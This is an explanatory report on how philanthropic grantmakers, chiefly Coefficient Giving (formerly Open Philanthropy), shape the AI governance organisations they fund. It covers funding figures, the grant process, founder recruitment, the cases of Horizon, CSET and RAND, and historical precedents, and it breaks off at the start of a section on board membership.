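# Grantmakers as advisers, strategists and board members of the AI governance organisations they fund

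## AI governance funders and the work of a grantmaker

AI governance research is the study of how governments, companies and international bodies should direct the development and use of artificial intelligence. Its subjects include safety rules for developers of the most capable models, export controls on chips, liability for harm, and agreements between states. Think tanks, university centres and small nonprofits do much of this research, and philanthropic foundations fund a large part of it.

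A grantmaker, often called a program officer, is a foundation employee who finds, investigates and recommends grants. The organisation or person that receives a grant is the grantee. In AI governance, grantmakers often also advise grantees, write strategy, help start organisations, sit on boards, and take jobs with groups they once funded. A funder's priorities could pass to its grantees through these relationships, even if no written condition requires it.

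Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, distinguish two communities of funders in the field. The AI ethics community concentrates on bias, transparency and power, while the extreme-risk community concentrates on catastrophic and even existential risk. They admit that this division oversimplifies, since many people care about both. The division matters here because most of the public record of hands-on grantmaking comes from the extreme-risk community, and mainly from one funder within it.

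### Who pays

That funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the $7 billion it has given away across all causes came from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff. They work through Coefficient, which they co-founded and Tuna chairs. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford PACS, a Stanford University centre that studies philanthropy, Tuna described the approach as "investing heavily in grantmakers with deep expertise and trusting their judgment". Other donors now use the same staff, and they supplied more than $100 million in 2024 (Coefficient Giving, 2025) and over $200 million in 2025.

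Coefficient's staff formally only recommend grants to a separate legal entity, which carries out its own checks and pays. That entity may be Good Ventures, a body such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, or an affiliate of Coefficient. In practice, more than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient's leadership has conditionally approved have been funded, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone.

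Grants for AI safety have grown quickly. Open Philanthropy had made $330 million in grants for reducing extreme AI risk by 2023, by Campos and Schiff's count. In 2025, Coefficient committed $351 million to its work on AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field), up from $168 million in 2024. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. These totals do not list governance separately. Technical safety research received $157 million in 2025, according to chief executive Alexander Berger in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), which leaves $194 million for everything else. Governance spending could be lower than that, since the remainder also includes fieldbuilding, or higher, if the total leaves out some policy work.

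The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest, is the fullest list of the other funders in the extreme-risk community. It covers all of AI safety, including governance, and its compiler warns that many of the numbers are best guesses.

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
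| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences, financed by Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |

The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own, but the overall picture is similar with either figure. Coefficient supplied about 70% of the money from the bulletin's eleven funders in 2025, and its share would fall to a little over half on the 2026 estimates. A grantee that fell out with Coefficient in 2025 had few other sources of large grants, though that may be changing.

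Several older foundations fund AI governance from outside effective altruism, the movement that tries to direct resources where they do the most good and that shaped Coefficient's early staff. The Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network belong to a joint effort, Humanity AI, which in September 2026 opened a $10 million call for community-led projects on how people build, govern and use AI in education, labour and the arts (Humanity AI, 2026). Schmidt Sciences falls somewhere between these foundations and the effective altruist funders. It supports academic safety research, but most of its AI money goes to beneficial uses and faster progress. Far less is public about how grantmakers at all these foundations deal with their grantees than about how Coefficient's do, so findings about Coefficient may not hold for them.

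The AI companies are the newest source of money. Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) reported that the OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in October 2026, and can appoint the company's board. One of the foundation's three programmes, which it calls AI resilience, overlaps with Coefficient's interests. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged 80% of their own equity, and nonprofits began preparing to expand after the company's stock market listing in November, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

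It is unclear how much of this money will reach governance research. Some of it would pay people to study the companies whose shares produced it, and perhaps to propose limits on them. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of the leading developers is coming to depend on those developers' valuations. The older donors may not reduce this dependence much, since Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed to AI as well.

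### One grant from first contact to renewal

Coefficient's staff find most of their grantees themselves. For a think tank that wants to study how AI companies should report accidents to governments, the process would usually start when a grantmaker gets in touch to ask about the work, rather than with an application. If that conversation goes well, the grantmaker writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague, who decides whether the idea deserves a closer look. Some of Coefficient's funds skip the note, and certain senior staff can recommend grants from a small discretionary pool without the standard approval.

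The grantmaker and the think tank talk most during the investigation, which typically lasts one to three months and takes around 20 hours of the grantee's time. Complex or multi-year grants take four to six months. The grantmaker asks what the think tank would do, why it would matter, what might go wrong, and how it would use a smaller or larger sum. These questions are routine due diligence, but they also give the think tank's director a fair idea of which parts of the plan the grantmaker likes.

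Next, the grantmaker writes up the case for senior staff, who usually decide within two weeks. The grantee is not normally involved at this stage. Occasionally the internal discussion leads to a substantial revision, such as a narrower focus or money for an extra hire, and the grantmaker takes the new version back to the grantee before resubmitting it. A funder's preferences can directly change a project in this way, and the signed agreement may not show the change.

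After approval, a separate grants team handles the paperwork. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for US nonprofits other than universities and 50 days for US universities. Coefficient does not ask for formal written reports by default, although the law requires them for some grants, including many to individuals and foreign organisations. Instead, the grantmaker checks in by phone or with a form, commonly every six months, to ask about progress, difficulties and any questions left open at approval.

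When a grant is running out, an eligible grantee goes through another investigation, which now also considers its record. Renewals can be very large. Two Coefficient Giving grantmakers, Catherine Brewer and Luke Muehlhauser, recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. That is more than double what Coefficient had given the group over the previous four years. Coefficient says its grantmakers encouraged Epoch to propose a bigger plan, so they influenced at least the scale of the proposal. Teams may differ in what they do when they decide not to renew a grant. The animal welfare team often pays for one more year to ease the transition but does not guarantee it, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*.

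Much of this process became faster in 2026. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the lead investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that would draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Grantees wait less, but fewer colleagues are in a position to question a grantmaker's judgment, so the grantmaker's relationship with the grantee matters more.

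Open calls differ somewhat because the applicant writes first. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance took expressions of interest until January 2026 for work including research and training programmes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also takes applications in rounds. A grantee that applies this way may have had much less contact with a grantmaker before receiving the money.

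### General support, restricted grants and formal conditions

The recipient of a general support grant may spend it on any part of its work, including salaries, rent, or projects conceived after the grant began. In an example from outside governance research, the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 local nonprofits, which may choose any AI tool or none. A restricted grant pays only for a stated purpose, such as a study of accident reporting. If a think tank's director decides halfway through that chip exports are more urgent, the grant will not cover the switch unless the funder agrees.

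A formal condition is a written term that the grantee must meet to receive or keep the money. It differs from a restriction, which limits what the money can buy, and it can apply to a general support grant as well as a restricted one. Coefficient's animal welfare team, for instance, requires most grantees to have a sexual harassment policy that meets a list of standards, but this does not limit which campaigns they run. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Approach to Due Diligence*, the foundation may deal with a risky grant by attaching conditions to the grant or to individual payments, adding check-ins, or delaying funding until the grantee has fixed a problem.

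The largest recent example is a grant to Resolution, a new technical research organisation under the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In 2026, six weeks after the first conversation, Coefficient awarded it $160 million, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million plus $52 million "conditional on a combination of hiring success and compute needs" (compute is the processing power for its experiments). About a third of the money depends on how the organisation grows. The terms Resolution has made public don't tie the money to a research result or a policy position.

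Resolution gives no hiring target and no threshold for compute. Unless the agreement contains exact figures, somebody at Coefficient will have to judge whether the hiring has succeeded, and will presumably talk to Resolution first. Coefficient is initially Resolution's only funder, so for now no other donor could make up the $52 million.

### Conditions, requests, advice and expectations

Most communication between a grantmaker and a grantee never becomes a condition of the grant. The think tank's grant agreement might include the condition "We will release the second payment once you have hired a research director", and the think tank would lose money if it failed to meet it. If the grantmaker asks at a check-in, "Could you send me the draft before you publish it?", that is a request, and the director can refuse without breaking the agreement, though refusing may feel awkward. The grantmaker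 might also offer advice, such as "If I were you, I'd drop the state legislation and put everyone on federal policy." The director is free to ignore this advice, but it may well be good, since a grantmaker who talks to dozens of organisations knows things that no single grantee does.

Grantees sometimes act on expectations that the grantmaker has never stated. For example, a think tank's director might tell a colleague, "They've never asked for it, but let's open the renewal application with the federal work." The director may be right about what the funder wants, or may be guessing. The think tank's plans change either way, and the grantmaker might be surprised to learn of it.

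It is hard for a grantee to treat advice as only advice when it comes from a grantmaker who will recommend for or against next year's budget, however sincerely the grantmaker means it. Funders sometimes put hints in writing, too. In its AI governance call, reproduced on the grant-listing site Granted AI, Coefficient says that familiarity with the perspective behind its AI grantmaking "will likely improve applicants' odds of success". It also says it expects many strong applicants to hold views that differ significantly from those of most of its AI staff. An applicant could reasonably take this as permission to disagree, or as a reason to study the funder's views closely before applying.

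### Hands-on grantmaking and its four roles

Funders began working this way well before there was much AI governance to fund. In 1997 "Virtuous Capital", an article by Christine Letts, William Ryan and Allen Grossman in the *Harvard Business Review*, argued that foundations paid for programmes but neglected the organisations running them. It suggested that foundations could learn from venture capitalists, who stay with a young company for years, coach its managers and sit on its board. This approach became known as venture philanthropy. The comparison has an obvious weakness, because a foundation, unlike a venture capitalist, owns no stake whose eventual value could show whether its advice was any good.

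The approach suits funders whose fortunes came from technology, and Olson expects donors with new AI money to follow startup habits as well. Coefficient has extended it to creating grantees. Berger wrote in the 2026 letter that for many of its best grants the staff first "had to recruit a founder or — effectively — incubate an organization". In the same letter, Berger warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation believes it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. Berger wants staff to take full responsibility for a problem and still defer to what grantees know, but concedes that these aims are in tension.

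Besides deciding grants, grantmakers in AI governance may advise particular grantees on what to work on, whom to hire or how fast to grow. Some work out what the whole field needs, as Open Philanthropy's staff did when they published their priorities for AI governance. Others join a grantee's board and share legal responsibility for running the organisation, as Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy did at OpenAI after a $30 million grant. People also move between jobs at funders and grantees, taking their contacts and opinions with them. One person can fill several of these roles with the same organisation, sometimes while also deciding whether to recommend its next grant.

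## Grantmakers as advisers and strategists

A grantmaker who advises comments on the grantee's own plan. If a think tank is preparing a study of how AI companies should report accidents, the grantmaker might suggest talking to aviation regulators, or hiring a lawyer before a second economist. A grantmaker who makes strategy decides what the whole field should work on. They might decide that accident reporting deserves more money than work on chip exports, or that someone should found an organisation to collect the reports. They may reach that conclusion before any grantee exists.

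In daily work, advising and setting strategy overlap. In Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), three grantmakers describe how they spend their time. Abbey Chaver, who works on AI security, began by listing the research that seemed most necessary, estimating how many people were working on each part, and identifying the largest gaps. Chaver has been trying to fill those gaps ever since, partly by persuading security professionals to start projects and partly by brainstorming with grantees about how to strengthen theirs. If Chaver makes similar suggestions to five or six grantees and most of them agree, the result is a strategy for AI security research, even though each grantee has only taken advice.

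Chris Bakerlee, who works on biosecurity, gave an example closer to plain advice. ERA, which runs research fellowships, proposed a new programme on AI and biology. Bakerlee tested its assumptions, asked for more information, gave input on the programme's structure and recommended the grant, all in slightly less than two months. The idea was ERA's own, but the input came before the funding decision, when an applicant has the most reason to accept it. Trevor Levin, an AI governance grantmaker, described a call with a grantee to agree on success criteria for its project. That is harder to classify, because helping to set the criteria also helps to shape the work.

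One rough test of a grantmaker's influence is whether the project would exist without them. ERA's programme might well have found another funder, but a project that began because Chaver persuaded its founder probably would not exist otherwise. Most documented cases fall between these two. Influence depends on how many projects a grantmaker works with as well as how closely. Coefficient Giving told applicants in a 2025 job advertisement for its technical safety team that a grantmaker influences dozens of research projects at once.

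### The 2020 priorities

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking, explained its strategy in late 2020 in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. He opened with a precedent from 1991, when the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the danger from the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons as the country broke up. Carnegie's president arranged a meeting at which the task force presented its report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Ash Carter, who had co-written the report, stayed behind to help draft a law. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser used the example only to show how much technology governance can achieve, and said he was not suggesting that AI resembles loose nuclear weapons. The example also shows a funder doing more than paying for work, since the report might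 have reached less important readers without the meeting.

Open Philanthropy defined AI governance broadly, to include the norms and internal processes of companies as well as laws. Its work in this field focused on transformative AI, meaning software that affects the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Software could meet this definition without human-level intelligence. For example, a few narrow systems could qualify if the United States and Russia used them to automate parts of nuclear command and this led to an accidental nuclear war.

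Muehlhauser argued that deciding what to do was difficult because, for many intermediate goals, nobody knew whether success would be good or bad. An intermediate goal is something a funder can pursue now in the hope of a better outcome later, such as tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe. Such regulation might reduce catastrophic risks, but it might also give an advantage to states with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might make politics less of a struggle over fixed resources, or leave too little time to test safeguards. Muehlhauser called this kind of doubt "sign uncertainty". It is separate from doubt about whether the effort will work at all.

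Muehlhauser's worked example shows how much the difference can cost. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected benefit is

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose that a third of those failures would do harm on the same scale, so that the grant has a 40% chance of 100 units of benefit, a 20% chance of 100 units of harm and a 40% chance of nothing. The expected benefit falls to

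0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 0 = 20 units,

or one unit for every $50,000. The chance of success has not changed, and success is still twice as likely as harm, but the grant has lost half its value. If the chance of harm rose to 40%, the expected benefit would be zero. Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, in which a few great successes make up for many grants that achieve nothing. That approach can absorb a lot of harmless failures but far fewer harmful ones.

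The arithmetic depends entirely on the probabilities, which are a matter of judgment for a law that nobody has written yet. A grantmaker's opinion about whether a policy would backfire could therefore determine whether the people working on it got any money.

Open Philanthropy responded to this uncertainty by funding four kinds of work. It paid for research into how AI might develop and which intermediate goals would help, including work at GovAI, a research group then based at Oxford. It supported research and advocacy for the few goals it had come to favour, such as better ways to establish with high confidence that an advanced AI system will behave as intended. It tried to bring capable people into the field through scholarships and career advice. It also paid for training and advice for governments and companies, including through grants to the Wilson Center and to CSET, Georgetown University's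 Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Muehlhauser listed 37 grants that Open Philanthropy had made since 2015 at least partly for their effect on AI governance. Seventeen were from 2020. Choosing people was already a large part of the strategy, as eleven of the entries name individual researchers, including Allan Dafoe, whose work Open Philanthropy supported at Yale and then at Oxford.

At this stage, Open Philanthropy was mostly choosing which questions received attention and leaving the answers open, so a grantee eager to please it would have found few policy positions to copy. Muehlhauser wrote that it had no concrete list of intermediate goals because its expectations about them were still changing a great deal. It was also willing to fund people with no interest in transformative AI, as long as their work seemed likely to help. A think tank could therefore accept a grant for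 its own reasons and advance a strategy it did not share.

### From open calls to recruiting founders

By July 2024 the funder could be much more specific. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* (2024) invited short expressions of interest in six areas: law, international governance, detailed proposals for government policy, policies for the companies developing the most capable models, analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, and technical AI governance. The last of these covers tools such as tests of what a model can do and security for its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Work without major relevance to catastrophic risks was ineligible.

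The call left more room for disagreement than its list of subjects suggests. Coefficient Giving explained in its guidance on research projects that applicants could propose to show that a policy would be unfeasible or unwise. The funder has been more directive about technical research. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) described 21 areas of technical safety, with a star beside the favourites and a dagger beside those where applicants would face a high bar. Researchers could therefore compare possible projects against the funder's preferences before writing a proposal.

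After submitting a first form and then a fuller proposal, successful applicants to the governance call also had to discuss the project with the grantmaker investigating the grant, and could "clarify and evolve" it in that conversation. An open call could therefore lead to the same sort of advice as a private approach. In October 2024, Open Philanthropy became more selective about which applications it took further because it had received more than its staff could handle. When the call closed in January 2026, Coefficient moved more staff time into finding and filling gaps itself.

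The reason, according to Muehlhauser's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), is that funders never receive promising applications for most of the things they would like to see. In the alternative, which Muehlhauser calls "active grantmaking", the grantmaker works out what project would fill an important gap, headhunts a suitable founder, and convinces that person to accept the money and build it. Muehlhauser's examples of gaps include policy work in neglected countries, tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour in everyday use, technology for checking compliance with international treaties, and better tracking and reporting of AI incidents, which is relevant to the think tank's study of accidents.

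This is a strong form of strategy-making, because the grantmaker has a plan before it has a grantee. Muehlhauser added that the project changes to suit the founder's strengths and strategic perspectives. How much it changes presumably depends on the founder, since a former official with thirty years' experience can rewrite the plan more easily than someone who entered the field because a grantmaker approached them.

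Coefficient then began hiring for this work on a larger scale. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a spring 2026 advertisement for jobs in global catastrophic risks (GCR), described Coefficient's grantmaking as "increasingly proactive". The governance team, which had distributed more than $140 million in 2025, wanted someone who could map how political coalitions form and invest in lasting cross-party support, as well as a strategist with experience of issue campaigns. A separate special projects team wanted staff to write proposals for new organisations, recruit and develop their founders, and stay involved once the organisations existed. The same staff would write memos intended to change how other funders and decision-makers think.

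A grantmaker in such a job can back an opinion with a great deal of money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient employee's post about the same hiring round, estimated that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. The post was a recruiting pitch, so its writer had good reason to make the role sound important. The job advertisement gave a more cautious figure, an average of more than $10 million a year for each grantmaker, which is still larger than the annual budget of many think tanks.

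By September 2026, Coefficient Giving was also publicly advertising for founders. Its *About Project Tailwind* describes a call for people to launch AI safety initiatives, supported by talent scouts, bounties for successful referrals and more direct outreach. *Build something important*, its list of initiatives, consists of ideas that individual grantmakers have endorsed and want to fund. Funding ranges from $200,000 to develop an idea to more than $200 million for a large organisation with a strong team, according to Coefficient's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Founders may reject the whole list and pitch something better, and Coefficient expects the best founders to have strong opinions. The share of Tailwind's money that goes to unlisted ideas would be a useful measure of how much of the strategy comes from outside Coefficient.

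### Horizon

The Horizon Institute for Public Service began inside its funder. Horizon trains technical experts, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and pays for them to spend a year or two in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had the idea while recruiting staff for CSET in 2019. Many applicants knew the technology well but had no policy experience, and there were few programmes he could send them to.

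Zwetsloot already knew some of Open Philanthropy's staff because it was CSET's main funder. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot recalled having no experience of running a nonprofit and no legal entity to receive a grant, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the fellowship as a trial. Zwetsloot and colleagues worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own organisation and pay the fellows directly. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit, with launch grants from Open Philanthropy and some money from other donors. It spent $2.66 million in its first independent year.

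Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) presented this history as evidence of influence. It reported that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon, and that fellows were working for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the Senate majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation. Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine replied that the funder had no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even during the consulting period. Zwetsloot likewise told the Chronicle that it had been a "really hands-off relationship" from the start.

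The most awkward evidence for both organisations is a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. According to Politico, it said the programme would look at candidates who shared the funder's interests in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. By the time Politico looked, Horizon's page about the programme no longer included this language. Both organisations said they did not screen candidates for their beliefs about long-term AI risks.

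These statements are partly compatible. Someone can be interested in catastrophic risks without believing they are likely, and the 2022 document also promised to value ideological diversity and to expect no particular worldview. Horizon might have dropped the sentence to hide a preference, or because a newly independent organisation had no reason to recruit on its old funder's behalf. Potential applicants in 2022 could still see the funder's priorities in the description of a good candidate, which could have affected who applied even if nobody used the sentence to choose among the applications.

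Fellows went on to do fairly varied things. Zwetsloot mentioned work on auditing AI tools for equity, on technology infrastructure in Africa and on biotechnology in Russia, and one fellow helped to run a federal programme of free COVID tests. Zwetsloot said Horizon lets the fellows and their hosts set the agenda, and refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. These are the director's own examples, so they show that fellows could work on other subjects, but not how often they did.

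Horizon is hard to classify as a case of either advice or strategy. The idea was Zwetsloot's, but helping capable people into policy careers had been one of Open Philanthropy's published priorities since 2020. A first-time director without a legal entity also probably could not have raised $3 million elsewhere. It is less clear how long Horizon depended on Open Philanthropy. In 2023, Zwetsloot did not answer Politico's question about Open Philanthropy's share of Horizon's funding, and Levine would not give Politico a total for spending on the fellows after the first grant.

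### CSET

Open Philanthropy also made CSET possible, with much more money. The think tank received $55 million ahead of its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021, and Politico reported that almost all of its funding came from Open Philanthropy. Its founding director was Jason Matheny, a former head of IARPA, the US intelligence community's agency for advanced research. Helen Toner, a former research analyst at Open Philanthropy, was its first director of strategy.

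It is much less clear who designed CSET. Open Philanthropy must have approved some plan before committing $55 million, and if it followed its usual process, a grantmaker questioned the scope, staffing and budget. But Matheny may have brought a finished proposal that the funder accepted, or the funder may have first decided that Washington needed such a centre and then looked for someone to lead it. The first would be an unusually large grant with advice attached, and the second would be active grantmaking several years before Muehlhauser explained the term. Toner's move is evidence that someone who knew the funder's thinking helped set the centre's direction, but Toner did so as a CSET employee.

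CSET's work fitted the funder's strategy well. In 2020, Muehlhauser cited the CSET grant as an example of support for better-informed advice to governments, especially on technological competition between great powers. A CSET spokesperson, Tessa Baker, told Politico in 2023 that the centre kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research projects and recommendations, and pointed out that some of its researchers emphasised present-day harms as well as long-term risks. Baker's statement covers decisions after the launch, but if Open Philanthropy did shape CSET, much of that probably happened earlier, when the people involved were deciding what kind of institution to build.

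### Karnofsky and if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, for years one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, tried to influence the field by publicly arguing for if-then commitments, which are promises that AI developers make about dangers that have not yet appeared. If a model has a certain capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must delay releasing or developing it until certain protections are in place. A responsible scaling policy is a company's set of such promises, with stronger safeguards for more capable models.

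ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and is now called METR, published an explanation of these policies in September 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that month. ARC Evals was then part of the Alignment Research Center, an Open Philanthropy grantee. Anthropic was not a grantee, but Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in it in 2021. Politico reported that Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

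In his October 2023 essay "We're Not Ready", Karnofsky defended scaling policies as a good compromise between people who wanted to pause AI development and people who did not. He made the case more fully in September 2024 in "If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction". By then he was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He joined Anthropic in early 2025.

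Open Philanthropy's call for governance proposals also named if-then commitments among the company policies that applicants might develop and test. The version that Coefficient Giving published under its old name listed suggested readings, including a piece on responsible scaling policies and "The Most Important Century", a series of essays by Karnofsky. Applicants might reasonably have concluded that the funder favoured this approach.

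The overlap is easy to overinterpret. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks by the middle of 2024, and a call for work on company policy would have been odd if it had left them out. The funder had also asked people to vet such policies, so a critical study was eligible. And because Karnofsky made his case in public, opponents of scaling policies could read and answer it, which they cannot do when a grantmaker makes a suggestion to a grantee on the phone. But a grantee that disagreed still had to consider that Karnofsky was in charge of AI strategy at a major source of its income.

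### The gifts to RAND

RAND, a large policy research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, is the hardest case to classify. Matheny became its president in 2022. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on risks from advanced AI, and in May it gave $10 million for biosecurity. Politico reported that both sums were for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Open Philanthropy later gave another $2.5 million, also for Matheny to spend at his discretion, on Muehlhauser's recommendation. Matheny spent the $2.5 million on a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research that policymakers need on emerging technology and security.

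On paper, the funder gave RAND the money and let it choose its own projects within a broad subject, which is close to the opposite of setting strategy. If Matheny had chosen a topic the grantmakers found dull, they would have had no written basis for objecting.

The choice of Matheny limits how much was really left open. Open Philanthropy said it was impressed by his earlier work at IARPA, CSET and the White House. It had already funded CSET, which Matheny founded, so it had seen what he did with a large budget and few restrictions. A funder gains less from setting conditions when it can predict a person's decisions. This is selection, meaning the choice of grantees who already share the funder's priorities, and it can produce the work a funder wants without any instructions or advice.

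RAND's reply does not fully answer this point. Its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis or outcomes, and that the money had no bearing on its recommendations about long-term AI dangers. Such rules can protect a researcher from a funder who wants to change a conclusion, but they don't stop a funder from giving more resources to people whose conclusions it expects to like.

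In April 2023, the month of the first gift, a RAND information scientist named Jeff Alstott emailed members of the Omidyar Network a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI systems. He wrote that about 40 congressional staff had already seen it, and noted that it was not a RAND report. The new money probably did not produce the proposal, since drafting and circulating it must have taken a while. It looks more like work that was under way among people who already shared many of the funder's concerns.

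There is still a good argument for discretionary gifts like these. A grantmaker in San Francisco knows less than RAND's president about which studies a government department will use, so a restricted grant might have paid for the wrong ones. But the funder still has to choose who will decide how to spend the money, and with a discretionary gift that choice is nearly its whole strategy.

### What grantees make of advice

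Grantees value advice under certain conditions. The best evidence comes from the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a US nonprofit that runs confidential surveys of grantees for foundations. Its 2008 report "More than Money" analysed answers from thousands of grantees of more than a hundred foundations about the help they had received besides the grant itself. This help included advice on strategy and management, introductions to other funders, and news about their field.

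Most of the grantees who received such help received only two or three types of it, and they rated their experience hardly better than grantees who received none. Grantees were substantially more positive if they received at least eight types of help, or if the help focused on their field, such as research, introductions to its leading figures and opportunities to meet. Occasional suggestions from a grantmaker seem to do little for a grantee, but someone who knows the whole field well can be very useful. This also supports having grantmakers act as strategists, because strategists can offer that knowledge.

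Much depends on the individual grantmaker. Kevin Bolduc, Phil Buchanan and Judy Huang of the same center found in "Luck of the Draw", a 2007 article in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, that grantees of a single foundation could have very different experiences depending on which program officer they got. This should worry Coefficient's grantees more than it would have a few years ago, because a typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the grantmaker.

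These surveys predate nearly all of the money in AI governance, and they measure how grantees felt about the help. A director may be grateful for advice that gradually reshaped the organisation to suit the funder. Surveys of current grantees also leave out organisations that the funder turned down or that folded, which might have viewed the advice less favourably.

### Two precedents

Historians have argued for decades about Warren Weaver, a mathematician who became director of natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932 and worked very much like Coefficient's grantmakers. He thought biology would advance fastest if researchers applied the methods of physics and chemistry to it, and he built a programme around that belief. He travelled constantly between laboratories, wrote detailed notes on the scientists he met, and in 1938 used the term "molecular biology" for the field the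 foundation was funding.

In the early 1930s, for example, the chemist Linus Pauling was studying the structure of minerals and small molecules, and needed money for it. According to Thomas Hager's biography *Force of Nature*, Weaver let Pauling know that the foundation cared much more about biology, and Pauling's research moved towards haemoglobin and other proteins. Weaver's encouragement mattered more than any requirement to reach a particular result. Pauling does not seem to have suffered from this influence, since he went on to do some of the century's most important work on proteins.

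Robert Kohler, writing in *Minerva* in 1976, presented Weaver as an effective manager of science who shaped research by choosing which people and projects to back. Pnina Abir-Am disagreed in *Social Studies of Science* in 1982. In Abir-Am's account, the programme mostly moved instruments and techniques from physics into biology and favoured established scientists. It passed over more original thinkers, such as a group around the biochemist Joseph Needham at Cambridge who hoped to found an institute. Later writers gave the foundation credit for a discipline that its policy had not really foreseen. Several historians objected, and Abir-Am answered them in the same journal two years later.

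They agreed that Weaver had chosen a direction and spent heavily on it, but disagreed about what would have happened otherwise. The success of molecular biology cannot settle that. Weaver may have changed the course of research by Pauling and others, or he may have picked the right scientists when they were going to turn to proteins anyway. The same uncertainty applies to any AI governance funder that names a subject, pays the most promising people to work on it, and later points to the subject's success.

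In "How Foundations Shape Social Movements" (*Social Problems*, 2007), the sociologist Tim Bartley studied forest certification, in which independent inspectors approve timber from well-managed forests and shops sell it under a label. Earlier critics had mostly asked whether foundations tame protest movements by funding their moderate groups. Bartley found a more ambitious effort, in which a set of American foundations coordinated their grants to build a field of organisations around certification, including standard-setting bodies, groups that encouraged companies to buy certified wood, and environmental campaigners.

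Some of those campaigners protested against large retailers that sold timber from old forests, which gave the retailers a reason to want the label. The foundations did not need to stop the protests, because the protests now helped a market-based system that the foundations preferred. Campaigners could decide for themselves what to say and whom to picket while still filling a role that someone else had planned.

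Muehlhauser's 2020 priorities describe a similar ambition at Open Philanthropy, which wanted to build institutions, professional networks and ways of credentialing people as well as fund research. The main difference is the number of funders. The forestry foundations had to persuade one another that certification was the right answer before they could build a field around it, and a sceptical foundation could stay out or back a rival approach. In AI governance work on extreme risks, one funder has supplied so much of the money that its grantmakers could start building without first persuading other funders.

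## Grantmakers on the boards of the organisations they fund

A think tank's chief executive can reject a grantmaker's advice, at some risk to the next grant. The advice is harder to reject if the grantmaker also sits on the think tank's board, because board members can fire the chief executive.

### What directors can do and what they owe

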